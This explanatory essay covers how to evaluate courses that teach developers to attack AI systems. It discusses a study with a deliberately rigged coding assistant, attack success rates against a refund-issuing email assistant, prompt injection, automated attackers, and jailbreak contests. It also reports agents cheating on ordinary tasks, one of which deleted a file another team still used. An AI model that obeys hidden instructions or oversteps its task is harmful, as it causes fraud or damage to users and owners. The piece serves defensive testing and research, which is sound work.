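Developers also decide whether to accept the code an AI assistant gives them. In *Aware but Unprepared*, the study with the tampered assistant, 58 of the 61 students submitted the weak form of encryption the assistant suggested in the first task. In the second task, 60 submitted a suggested setting that can let an attacker run commands on the computer.

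Of the 61 students, 51 had completed a security course, and 31 had said beforehand that they distrusted the security of AI-written code. In the first task, 28 of those 31 still submitted the insecure code.

The study can't show how often people accept insecure code from an ordinary assistant, which doesn't make the same bad suggestion every time. Some students might also have made the same mistakes without AI, and the study had no group that worked without it. The setting in the second task is dangerous only if the program passes untrusted text to the command, so some of those submissions may have been harmless as written.

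All three students who avoided the first mistake had expressed distrust, and the researchers call a critical attitude a crucial first step. But even if distrust made no difference, there would be about a one in eight chance that all three had expressed it. The students' prompts may be more informative, since two of the three had asked the assistant for a secure form of encryption. Kharma and colleagues similarly trained their twelve developers to state security requirements in their prompts.

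After the tasks, the students received a report that revealed the deception and explained the flaws in their code. Among the 21 whose answers the researchers could compare, the number who distrusted the security of AI-written code rose from 10 to 15. This isn't surprising, since they had just learned that the assistant was rigged. Nobody tested whether they checked the next piece of code more carefully.

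The researchers found the flaws with two programs that scan code for known security mistakes. A development team could run the same programs automatically on every change to catch common coding errors like the ones in the study. The programs probably wouldn't flag an email assistant that sends messages without approval, because that code may be doing what its developer intended.

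## Measuring the safety of the systems that trained developers ship

To evaluate a course in attacking AI systems, an employer could ask the developers whether they liked it, quiz them, watch how they work afterwards, or attack the products they ship. Donald Kirkpatrick, an American professor, popularized these four ways of judging training in 1959, and evaluators still call them Kirkpatrick's levels. The definitions below follow Kirkpatrick Partners' *The New World Kirkpatrick Model* (2024). The examples concern a developer building an email assistant that can issue refunds.

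| Level | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Whether participants find the training enjoyable, engaging and relevant to their jobs | She gives the course five stars |
| Learning | Whether they gain the intended knowledge, skills, attitude, confidence and commitment | She can explain how a sentence in an email can steer the model |
| Behaviour | Whether they apply it at work | Months later, she makes the assistant ask a person before it issues a refund |
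| Results | Whether the training and the support around it produce the intended outcomes | Fewer attacks on the finished assistant end in a fraudulent refund |

Support that developers receive alongside the training can affect the results. If a company trains its developers and also gives them a week away from other work to fix the problems they find, a fall in fraud could come from the training or the extra time.

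Evaluators measure trainees' reactions and learning, the lower levels of the Kirkpatrick model, far more often than they attack a finished product. *Applications of the Kirkpatrick Model in Post-secondary Health Sciences Education* covers 34 evaluations of courses for health workers. Thirty measured reactions, nearly always with a survey, and 29 measured learning.

A capture-the-flag score measures something between learning and behaviour. *Technology-enhanced training for prehospital mass-casualty incident preparedness*, a review of disaster training for emergency crews, adds a "Level 2+" for people who perform well in a realistic exercise, judged against an outside standard. Capturing a flag meets an outside standard, but many challenges don't involve realistic decisions, and even a realistic challenge doesn't measure what the player does at work.

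### Attack success rate

The most common measure of results for AI systems is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = successful attempts / all attempts

If 20 of 1,000 attempts get the assistant to issue a refund it shouldn't, the rate is 2%. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

Suppose training halves the rate to 1%. The chance becomes:

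1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

So halving the attack success rate cuts a persistent attacker's chance of getting in by only about a quarter. To bring that chance below 5%, the developer would need an attack success rate of about one in 2,000. The improvement still helps, because the attacker now needs 100 attempts on average instead of 50, which gives the company longer to notice and block him.

Testers should measure how often an attacker succeeds within one, ten and 100 attempts. They shouldn't calculate the ten- and 100-attempt rates from the one-attempt rate, because that assumes attempts are independent, and Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 showed that real attempts aren't.

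Published rates also measure different things. Wallace and colleagues count the share of test cases in which at least one attack succeeds, so their rate rises when the attacker gets more tries. In its public attack contests, the security company Gray Swan counts each message as an attempt, so a jailbreak that always works but takes 20 messages to build up would have a success rate of 5%. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a website that publishes safety results for AI models, participants in a November 2026 contest sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke a model's safeguards 157,308 times, a rate of 2.8%. But 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26%, succeeded at least once.

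Testers also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. If they count every time the model obeys a hidden instruction, the developer's approval step won't affect her score, even if it stops every fraudulent refund. They should count the fraudulent refunds that go out. Someone then has to play the employee who approves refunds, and a tester who knows that attacks are coming will catch more of them than a tired employee would, so the test will overstate how well the approval step works.

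### Unseen and adaptive attacks

A developer who knows the test attacks can block them without making the product much safer. Jia and colleagues report that researchers have tested defences with the instruction "Print exactly Hacked!" A filter that blocked the word "hacked" would get a perfect score on a test that used only that instruction. Wallace and colleagues warn that a model trained on a limited set of attacks quickly learns to resist those patterns but stays vulnerable to others. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data.

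The hidden test for developers who have taken a course should leave out the course's own exercises. Some attacks could use a technique from the course in new words, and others could use a technique the course didn't cover. If trained developers did better only on the first group, they would have learned to defend against particular techniques but not to limit the damage from an attack they hadn't foreseen.

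Even a hidden test is too easy if its attacks are fixed, as Nasr and colleagues showed with adapted attacks. Wallace and colleagues gave two automated attackers the same number of tries. One made separate attempts, while the other revised its attack after reading each response. The attacker that revised succeeded more often, and its lead grew with the number of tries. A fair comparison between two products therefore requires giving the attacker the same number of tries against each product and the same information about it.

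It makes sense to test the products with both a fixed set of attacks and an adaptive attacker. The fixed set makes the products easy to compare, while the adaptive attacker gives a better idea of what a determined attacker could do. A product that does well on the fixed set but badly against the adaptive attacker probably relies on recognising familiar wording.

### Lost usefulness

An email assistant that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, and nobody would want it. Testers therefore need to give the product ordinary work as well. Jia and colleagues recommend measuring what they call absolute utility:

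absolute utility = total score on ordinary tasks / number of tasks

Each task has a known correct answer. For the refund assistant, the tasks could be 200 genuine customer requests, and the assistant would get one point for each request it handles correctly.

Some researchers instead ask an AI judge whether the protected system's answers are better than a reference model's. Jia and colleagues object that if the reference model is weak, the protected and unprotected systems may beat it equally often even though both are poor. An employer comparing trained and untrained teams could make the same mistake by finding their products equally useful when neither is good enough to sell.

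If the product includes a detector that looks for attacks, testers should also measure how often it raises a false alarm:

false positive rate = harmless texts flagged / all harmless texts

Even a low false-alarm rate can create a lot of work. Suppose a company receives 10,000 emails a day, one of which is malicious, and its detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails. Staff will have to check about 100 false alarms for each real attack. Jia and colleagues point out that frequent false alarms can lead people to abandon a detector altogether.

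They also object to judging a detector only by how well it ranks attacks above harmless texts. A detector in a real product needs a cut-off to separate the two, and a detector with an excellent ranking score may still have a badly placed cut-off.

Testers should report safety and usefulness separately, because a single combined score would hide how much of one was lost to gain the other. If training lowers the attack success rate from 2% to 1% but the assistant completes 60% of its ordinary tasks instead of 90%, few employers would call the training a success. A bank might accept a smaller loss of usefulness that a shop would not.

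### Severity

Successful attacks can do very different amounts of harm. Reward Hacking in the Wild, a website that collects complaints about AI agents, uses a four-level scale for this in *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*. Negligible incidents do no real damage, minor ones cause a recoverable loss, significant ones take resources to fix, and severe ones are irreversible or critical.

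In a hypothetical example, testers attack an untrained team's assistant 1,000 times. Fifteen attacks produce a rude reply and five produce a fraudulent refund. Another 1,000 attacks on a trained team's assistant produce 25 rude replies and no fraudulent refunds. The trained team's assistant has a higher attack success rate, at 2.5% compared with 2%, but most companies would prefer it.

Testers could give each kind of harm a weight. If a rude reply counts as 1 and a fraudulent refund as *w*, the untrained team's total is 15 + 5*w* and the trained team's is 25, so the trained team does better when *w* is more than 2. Testers should choose the weights before they see the results, so that they can't pick values that favour the team they expected to win.

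### Recurrence and time to repair

If a red team finds that an assistant obeys instructions hidden in emails, the employer can check whether the same developers make this mistake in their next product:

recurrence rate = known flaws that reappear / known flaws that could have reappeared

The denominator excludes flaws that the new product couldn't have. If the next product is a calendar assistant that can't issue refunds, the absence of fraudulent refunds shouldn't count in its favor. But the assistant does read invitations from strangers, so its developers could repeat the mistake of trusting outside text.

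The recurrence of known flaws is a good measure of whether people have learned from an attack. It depends less on how hard testers look than a general search does, because they know what they are looking for. However, it covers only flaws that somebody has already found, so a team could avoid all of them and still ship a product with many new ones.

Time to repair runs from the report of a flaw until a retest confirms the fix. The average can mislead if it leaves out unfixed flaws. A team that repairs five of its ten flaws in two days each and ignores the rest will look five times faster than a team that repairs all ten in ten days each. Testers can avoid this by measuring the share of flaws still open after, say, 30 days.

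Successful training can also make the average worse. Suppose a team usually has eight easy flaws that take a day each to repair and two hard ones that take 20 days each. The average is:

(8 × 1 + 2 × 20) / 10 = 4.8 days

If training teaches the team to avoid all the easy flaws, only the hard ones remain and the average repair time rises to 20 days. The company now has fewer flaws and spends less time in total repairing them, but a manager who watched only the average would think the training had failed.

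### Reported flaws and incidents

Companies already keep records of reported flaws, so these are a tempting way to measure training. But the number of reports depends on how many flaws exist and on how many of them people find:

reported flaws = hidden flaws × share detected

Suppose a team's products have 40 hidden flaws before training and people find 25% of them, producing 10 reports. After training, the developers leave only 30 flaws, but they have also become better at noticing them and find 50%, so the number of reports rises to 15. Reports have increased by half even though training cut the number of flaws by a quarter.

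A team can also appear to improve when it hasn't. If a busy team spends less time looking and detects only 10% of its 40 flaws, its reports fall from 10 to four. An employer can partly avoid both problems by having the same outsiders test every product with the same amount of effort.

Two red teams working separately can also give a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose one finds 15 flaws, the other finds 12, and six appear on both lists. The second team found six of the first team's 15, or 40%. If it found 40% of all the flaws, the total is about 12 / 0.4 = 30. The teams found 21 different flaws between them, so they missed about nine. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. For software, the estimate will usually be too low, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws, which makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance.

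Incidents in deployed systems are closest to what an employer cares about, since they involve real customers and losses. But serious incidents are usually rare. If a product averages one a year and they occur at random, it has a 37% chance of a year without any. Training that halved the average would raise that chance only to 61%, so a year without a serious incident is weak evidence that training worked.

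People also notice and report only some incidents. Reward Hacking in the Wild has published 3,607 reports from public posts and describes them as "Reports, not verified events". An AI classifier sorted them and rated 121 (3.4%) as severe. Nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without trouble, so the reports can't be used to calculate an incident rate, and a rise in reports could mean that more people were using agents. Most of the reports concern agents that misbehaved on their own, for example by doing more than the user had asked, and prompt injection isn't among the 13 published categories.

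An employer has better information about its own product and could count confirmed incidents per million tasks, separate attacks from other failures, and rate the severity of each incident. It would still need to check whether trained developers had added better monitoring, which would detect more incidents.

### Who should carry out the attacks

Automated attackers are the easiest way to give every product the same test. OpenAI's GPT-Red, for instance, writes an attack, tries it on the target and revises it based on the response. A company may not need a specialised model for this. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, roughly matched human attackers on scenarios from a 2025 public contest when prompted for a single attack, though GPT-Red did much better.

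An automated attacker can also succeed by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach. GPT-Red is usually allowed to edit only one search result or other tool response, or a few unprotected files, and a mix of ordinary code and AI judges rejects attacks that break the rules. But it sometimes has access to the probability the target model assigned to each piece of its output, which an outside attacker might not have. It is also given a place to put its attack, so it would be unlikely to find a weakness like the outdated video program that Microsoft's red team discovered.

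Independent red teams can look for such weaknesses and judge how much harm they could do. These teams are expensive and vary in skill, so an employer should have equally skilled teams test both groups' products. Even a single team may improve with practice, which would make the products it tests last look less secure.

Public contests attract a wider range of attackers. Gray Swan relaunched its contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for people who find ways to jailbreak leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The contest hides the models' names from participants, which stops them from going easy on a model with a good reputation. However, a contest that lets people choose their targets may test some products far less than others. Many companies also couldn't let thousands of strangers attack a product connected to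 customers' emails.

In a build-break-fix contest, the developers test each other's work. This is inexpensive and gives them a reason to attack thoroughly, but it can produce a false result if trained and untrained teams attack each other. Suppose their products are equally secure, but trained attackers succeed in 4% of attempts and untrained attackers in 2%. The trained teams attack the untrained teams' products and succeed 4% of the time, while attacks on the trained teams' products succeed 2% of the time. Training appears to have halved the attack success rate, although it only made people better at attacking. To avoid this, the same attackers need to test both groups' products.

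### How much AI models differ

Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, shows how widely AI models' results can differ on a single test. One of its 17 tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a file another team was still using. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) gives the best and worst results on another of the tests, which measures resistance to indirect prompt injection.

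| Test | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on ordinary tasks | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% |
| Indirect prompt injection, 15 attacks | Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3% | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3% |
| November public contest, per message | GPT-6.1 Terra, 0.3% | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 11.4% |

Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst in both attack tests, with success rates for attackers of 94.3% in one and 11.4% per message in the other, a public contest. Eastmoney describes the 94.3% as the chance of hijacking the model across 15 different attacks. If this means that at least one of the 15 succeeded, and the attacks were independent, each attack would have succeeded about 17% of the time, which is much closer to the contest's 11.4%.

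Small differences in the tracker may be due to chance. The cheating test has only 25 scenarios, and Faisal reports an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which cheated 4.1% of the time. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers. Neither the small number of scenarios nor Gray Swan's business with developers could easily explain a gap as large as the one between 0.8% and 62.8%.

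Such gaps can't be attributed to developer training, because the tracker doesn't record who took a course and the models differ in size, training data, training methods and safeguards. Models from the same company also differ widely. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated between 8.0% and 19.5% of the time, compared with 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and a security course for staff seems unlikely to explain the difference. The leading company also changes with the test. OpenAI's models cheated least, while Google's newest were the hardest to hijack through prompt injection.

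The tracker also tests models rather than the applications built on them, so its results don't reflect an approval step or a restriction on what an assistant may do. Testing the applications would cover these, but a builder's choice of model could easily affect her application's score more than anything she learned on a course. Testers could separate the effects of model and design by attacking each application twice, once with the model its team chose and once with a standard model. If the trained teams did better only with the models they chose, their applications' designs were probably no safer. Training might have led them to choose better models, or they might have chosen those models anyway.

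## Designing a trial of AI red-teaming education

If a lottery decides which teams take a course, teams that would have chosen safer models anyway are equally likely to take it or not. If the two groups later differ by more than chance could explain, the difference must come from the course or from something that came with it, such as time away from other work.

Companies have already run randomised experiments on software developers, though not to test security training. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed experiments in which Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer gave randomly chosen developers an AI coding assistant. It compared how much work developers finished with and without the assistant. Microsoft assigned 1,130 of its developers by team, which makes about 180 teams at an average of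 6.2 people each.

*Security Incentivization* (2026) is closer in subject but much smaller. Eight student teams could earn bonus marks for reducing the security warnings that scanners gave about their code, and six teams could earn them for general code quality. The researchers assigned whole course sections rather than individual teams, and they did not assign them at random. Even if they had, there are only six ways to choose two of the four sections for the security bonus, so the choice that most favoured it would have come up by chance one time in six. A trial's strength depends mainly on how many units are randomized, not on how many people each unit contains.

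### From recruitment to the last test

The researchers would start by recruiting teams that each own one AI application, such as an email assistant that can issue refunds. Every team should agree to a year of testing before anyone knows which group it will be randomly assigned to. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* (Hemming and Taljaard, 2023) recommends this order because knowing the assignment may influence who signs up.

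The research organisation METR (2026) had a similar problem when developers submitted tasks and it randomly assigned each one to be done with or without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers it surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. A trial of training should therefore fix its list of applications before the lottery and account for each one at the end.

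Next, testers run a baseline test in which they attack a copy of each application 50 times and give it some ordinary work to do. If they find a severe flaw, such as one that lets a stranger empty a customer's account, they can't withhold it from the developers for a year. Reporting the flaw can itself teach the developers something, so the testers could send both groups the same kind of report on severe flaws and use different attacks in later tests. The trial would then measure what the course adds to a red-team report.

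A computer then randomly chooses which teams within each company take the course. It chooses separately among teams whose applications had high and low baseline attack success rates, so that neither the chosen teams nor the others start with most of the weak applications. The course takes place during working hours, and the researchers record who finishes.

Testers attack whatever each team is shipping one, six and twelve months after the training. The one-month test shows whether the team applied the training to its product. The later tests show whether the effect lasted and whether it carried over to features the team has built since. The researchers should name one of the three tests as the main result in advance, because three separate chances to find a significant difference could raise the risk of at least one false alarm from 5% to as much as 14%.

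The testers shouldn't know which teams took the course, since someone who expects a trained team's product to be secure may give up on it sooner. They might still guess who was trained if they see a new approval step in the product, so it helps to fix the number of attempts and have someone else judge the results from the logs.

### Teams and their neighbours

The lottery has to assign whole teams because everyone on a team works on the same assistant, and its attack success rate can't be divided between trained and untrained members. Hemming and Taljaard advise assigning the smallest unit that will work, which here means teams rather than departments, because a company has more teams.

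Lessons can still spread to the comparison teams. A trained developer might review another team's code, warn people in a company chat, or add a filter to a shared library. This is good for the company but makes the training look less effective than it is. If the course cuts attack success by 6 percentage points and the comparison teams get a third of that benefit, the trial will show a gap of only 4 points.

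Randomizing whole departments would reduce the spread of lessons from trained to untrained teams, but would leave fewer units to randomize. Researchers could also randomly choose some departments where nobody is trained. If untrained teams with trained neighbours do better than teams in those departments, lessons are spreading, and the researchers can estimate how much.

### What the comparison teams should get

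The apparent benefit of a course depends on what the comparison teams do. *Group-Based Interventions for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, a 2026 review, found that group therapy had an average effect of 0.89 standard deviations when the comparison patients were on a waiting list or got minimal attention. The effect was 0.28 against usual treatment and −0.12 against other active treatments, and neither was clearly different from zero. The studies also differed in other ways, but a course that looks excellent compared with no training may be no better than another use of the same hours.

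Comparison teams could get no training until after the last test, when they would take the course. This would show whether the course works better than what the company does now. It wouldn't show why, because the trained teams would also have spent a day thinking about security, which could help by itself.

The comparison teams could get a design checklist instead of the course, with questions such as which outside text the model reads and what it can do afterwards. A checklist costs almost nothing to hand out, so if these teams did as well as the trained teams, the company could drop the course.

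Each comparison team could instead spend the length of the course, say eight hours, fixing problems in its own application. *Control intervention design for preclinical and clinical trials*, a set of recommendations from stroke research, advises choosing a comparison that controls for the treatment's active ingredients. Equal repair time controls for hours and attention, which leaves practice in attacking as the main difference.

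For an employer, the most useful comparison is probably between training and repair time, because developers could otherwise spend those hours on repairs. The timing of the tests matters because teams that spent a day on repairs may well be ahead after one month, but trained teams may overtake them later, on features built after the repairs.

### How many applications

Suppose that attacks on untrained teams' applications succeed 30% of the time and the researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 24%. They choose a 5% significance level, which means accepting a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none. They also choose 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. If every attack were an independent piece of evidence, each group would need:

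(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.76) / 0.06² ≈ 855 attacks

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The middle bracket measures how much the results of individual attacks vary by chance, and 0.06 is the drop the trial is designed to detect.

Fifty attacks on one application aren't independent, because an assistant that obeys one email from a stranger will probably obey others. The intra-cluster correlation measures this similarity. It ranges from 0, if results for the same application are no more alike than results for different ones, to 1, if all attacks on an application have the same result. With an average success rate of 30%, a correlation of 0.2 implies that success rates vary between applications with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points.

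Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the standard correction, called the design effect:

1 + (50 − 1) × 0.2 = 10.8

The trial needs 10.8 times as many attacks as the simple calculation suggested. Dividing by 50 attacks per application gives:

855 × 10.8 / 50 ≈ 185 applications in each group

The baseline test can reduce the number of applications needed, because the analysis can adjust for how weak each application was at the start instead of treating those differences as noise. If applications' baseline and final rates correlate at *r*, the number needed is multiplied by 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.7, it falls to 95 applications per group.

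All of these inputs are assumptions, and some matter much more than others. Each row below changes only the assumption it names.

| Assumption | Applications per group |
|---|---|
| Fall from 30% to 24%, 50 attacks each, correlation within applications 0.2, no baseline adjustment | 185 |
| 10 attacks per application | 240 |
| 200 attacks per application | 175 |
| Correlation within applications 0.05 | 60 |
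| Correlation within applications 0.3 | 269 |
| Baseline adjustment, *r* = 0.7 | 95 |
| Baseline adjustment, *r* = 0.5 | 139 |
| A third of the benefit spreads, so 28% against 24% | 407 |
| Repair time gives half the benefit, so 27% against 24% | 715 |
| Fall of 1.7 points, from 30% to 28.3% | About 2,420 |

Running more attacks on the same application soon adds little information. Increasing the number from 50 to 200 reduces the applications needed per group by only ten, because testers are still learning about the same few products.

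The correlation of 0.7 may be optimistic. *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* found that most correlations between patients' baseline and later answers in health trials were between 0.4 and 0.6. Software may be steadier than people's health, or less steady if teams keep replacing their models. Attacking a few dozen applications twice in a pilot would give better estimates of this correlation and of the correlation within applications.

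The last row uses the 1.7-point gain from the phishing trial at UC San Diego Health. If AI red-teaming courses help developers no more than embedded lessons helped hospital staff, hardly any company could run a trial large enough to detect the effect. Even trials with thousands of people can be imprecise. Cui and colleagues combined results from 4,867 developers and estimated that those who used the coding assistant completed 26% more tasks, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 46%.

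### Offering a course and completing it

Suppose the trial ends with attack success 3 points lower in the training group, but only 60% of the teams that got the offer completed the course. The 3 points are the effect of offering it, averaged over everyone who got the offer. Edwards, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *Practical inference for a complier average causal effect in cluster randomised trials*, describe how to estimate the effect on those who complete it:

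3 / 0.6 = 5 points

This works only if no comparison team took the course and the offer alone did nothing. A team that quit after an hour might already have learned that an email can steer the model. If such teams improved by 1 point, the effect on teams that finished would be:

(3 − 0.4 × 1) / 0.6 ≈ 4.3 points

*What are the statistical implications of treatment non‐compliance in cluster randomized trials* points out that the method also assumes one team's training doesn't affect another team's product. Lessons shared between teams would therefore distort this estimate too. Because each result is for a whole team, the researchers need a rule for when a team has completed the course. They might require that whoever decides the application's permissions and at least half of the other members finish it.

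Simply comparing teams that finished with teams that didn't would bring back the selection problem from the phishing trials.

For an employer planning a voluntary course, the relevant figure is 3 points. An employer planning a compulsory one might hope for 5, though teams that finish only because they have to may gain less. The share that finishes can also depend on how strongly the organisers encourage them. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of developers offered the coding assistant signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminder emails months later raised this to 42.5%.

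A trial needs a much larger sample when many teams don't finish the course. If the course lowers attack success by 6 points among teams that finish, but only 60% do, the gap between the groups is 3.6 points. Without a baseline adjustment, the trial would then need about 530 applications per group instead of 185. Using reminders and protected working time to raise completion is cheaper than recruiting hundreds of extra teams.

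### Waiting lists and stepped wedges

In a waiting-list trial, half of the teams take the course at the start and the others take it after the last test. In a stepped-wedge trial, teams take the course in an order set by the lottery. For example, a quarter of the teams might start every three months until all have taken it, and testers would attack every application at each step.

Companies may prefer the stepped wedge, because every team is trained before the trial ends and a few instructors can teach one batch at a time. But trained teams are then tested later, on average, than untrained ones. If a supplier releases a more resistant model mid-year, the course will look better than it is unless the analysis separates the model's effect from the course's. Hemming and Taljaard (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, conclude that researchers should usually prefer a design in which both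 groups run side by side, when one is feasible.

Developers' memories of a course fade, but the traditional analysis of a stepped wedge trial assumes that a treatment works at once and keeps working equally well. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials when the treatment effect varies* that dropping this assumption commonly requires a sample 1.5 to 3 times as large, and often much larger. A course's effect could change with the time since a team took it, or with the calendar date as AI models change. Lee, Turner and Kenny (2025) showed in *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary* that an analysis which allows for the wrong kind of change can make a benefit look like a harm.

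A stepped wedge also can't measure the effect after twelve months if every team has taken the course by then, because no untrained team is left for comparison. A fast rollout can also make the estimate very imprecise. In the electronics manufacturer's experiment, 3,054 developers were invited in random order to use the coding assistant, but everyone had access within six weeks. The estimated effect on completed work was a rise of 54%, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 30% to a rise of about 138%.

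Waiting lists may also lead people to put off changing until their turn comes. Cunningham, Kypri and McCambridge (2013), in *Exploratory randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of a waiting list control*, sent 185 problem drinkers the same kind of personal feedback, but told some that it was the treatment and others that they were on a waiting list for it. Four weeks later, 27.6% of the first group and 13.6% of the second were drinking within safe limits. This is only a hint, because the researchers hadn't planned to use this measure and the groups did not differ overall on the three planned measures. But a team might similarly put off fixing its refund assistant because it has a security course coming up. Comparison teams that get repair time in the meantime have less reason to wait.

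Teams in the control group may also lose patience and seek training elsewhere. Microsoft ended its experiment with AI coding tools early because developers in the control group had heard about the tools and wanted access. A developer who wants to practise prompt injection can find free exercises online, so the researchers should ask every team what other training it has had.

A waiting-list trial that gives the comparison teams time for repairs therefore looks like the better choice. If a company has already decided to train everyone in stages, it should at least choose the order at random. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* (Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues, 2015) argues that randomising the order gives better evidence than most non-randomised evaluations.

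### If a company won't draw lots

The best fallback is to test all the applications several times before and after the course, and compare the change among trained teams with the change among similar untrained teams over the same months. For example, if attack success fell from 30% to 22% for the trained teams and from 28% to 24% for the untrained teams, the estimated effect of the course would be a 4-point reduction. This is the trained teams' 8-point fall minus the untrained teams' 4-point fall, which serves as an estimate of what would have happened without the course.

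Comparing the change in trained teams with the change in untrained teams assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the course. Testing them several times beforehand can show whether they had been changing at the same rate, but not whether they would have continued to. They might not have if, for example, a manager hired a security specialist for a team at the same time as she sent it on the course. And if the company trains teams because their applications did badly in a test, some will do better next time simply because they were unlucky the first time.

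Cui and colleagues used both methods on the same developers. At Microsoft, the comparison of changes suggested that the coding assistant increased completed work by 8%, while the lottery estimate was 27%. At Accenture, the comparison of changes gave 53% and the lottery gave 18%. The lottery estimates were imprecise, so chance may explain part of these gaps. But the simpler method could err in either direction, so a company can't correct for the error by assuming that the method always overstates the training's benefit.

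### What can go wrong in a year

**Cost.** If a fifth of the applications drop out, the researchers have to recruit about 119 per group to end up with 95. Suppose each application costs $10,000 to recruit, train and set up for testing, and each attack costs $4 to run and check (both figures are invented). Four rounds of 50 attacks on 238 applications would cost about $190,000, and the applications themselves $2.38 million, so the trial would be expensive even with automated attackers. Few companies own 238 AI applications, so several would have to take part and share the cost. Paying participants less can make recruitment harder. METR cut its rate from $150 to $50 an hour and thinks this contributed to developers' reluctance to take part.

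**Staff turnover.** Some trained developers will leave, and others will move to comparison teams and take what they learned with them. Microsoft's experiment lost few people this way, and Cui and colleagues dropped the 16 who had switched organisations within the company. Over a year, many more might move, and they may differ from those who stay, so it is safer to keep each application in its original group, whoever works on it now. Layoffs can do more damage. Accenture abandoned a second experiment after a layoff affected 42% of the participants, which is another reason to involve several companies. Some teams will also cancel their applications. If trained teams cancel more often because they have realised that a product is too dangerous, excluding those products would hide a benefit of the course, so the researchers should report cancellations separately.

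A model update affects both groups of a waiting-list trial at about the same time, so it shouldn't favour either. It can still ruin the trial by making successful attacks too rare to compare the groups. Suppose a new model cuts attack success among untrained teams from 30% to 5%, and training still prevents a fifth of successful attacks. The gap between the groups is then 1 percentage point, and without a baseline adjustment the trial would need about 1,460 applications per group. Researchers can prepare for this by including an adaptive attacker that still succeeds fairly often against strong models. If they also test each application with a standard model, they should choose one they can run themselves, so that no supplier can change or retire it during the year.

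**Publication.** A company may be much happier to announce that its training works than that strangers can hijack a quarter of its products. If only the good results are published, readers will overestimate the benefit. The researchers can publicly register their plan before the lottery, so that readers can notice a missing result. Peng (2024) registered the coding-assistant experiments only afterwards. The contract should let the researchers publish whatever they find, after a delay for repairs and with results combined across companies. It can also keep names out, as the electronics manufacturer's did. In their talk about the UC San Diego Health trial, *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, Dameff and Mirian (2025) asked whether vendors should be the ones to collect, analyse and release data on security training. A firm that sells the course could supply the instructors,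 but someone else should run the lottery, carry out the attacks and hold the results.
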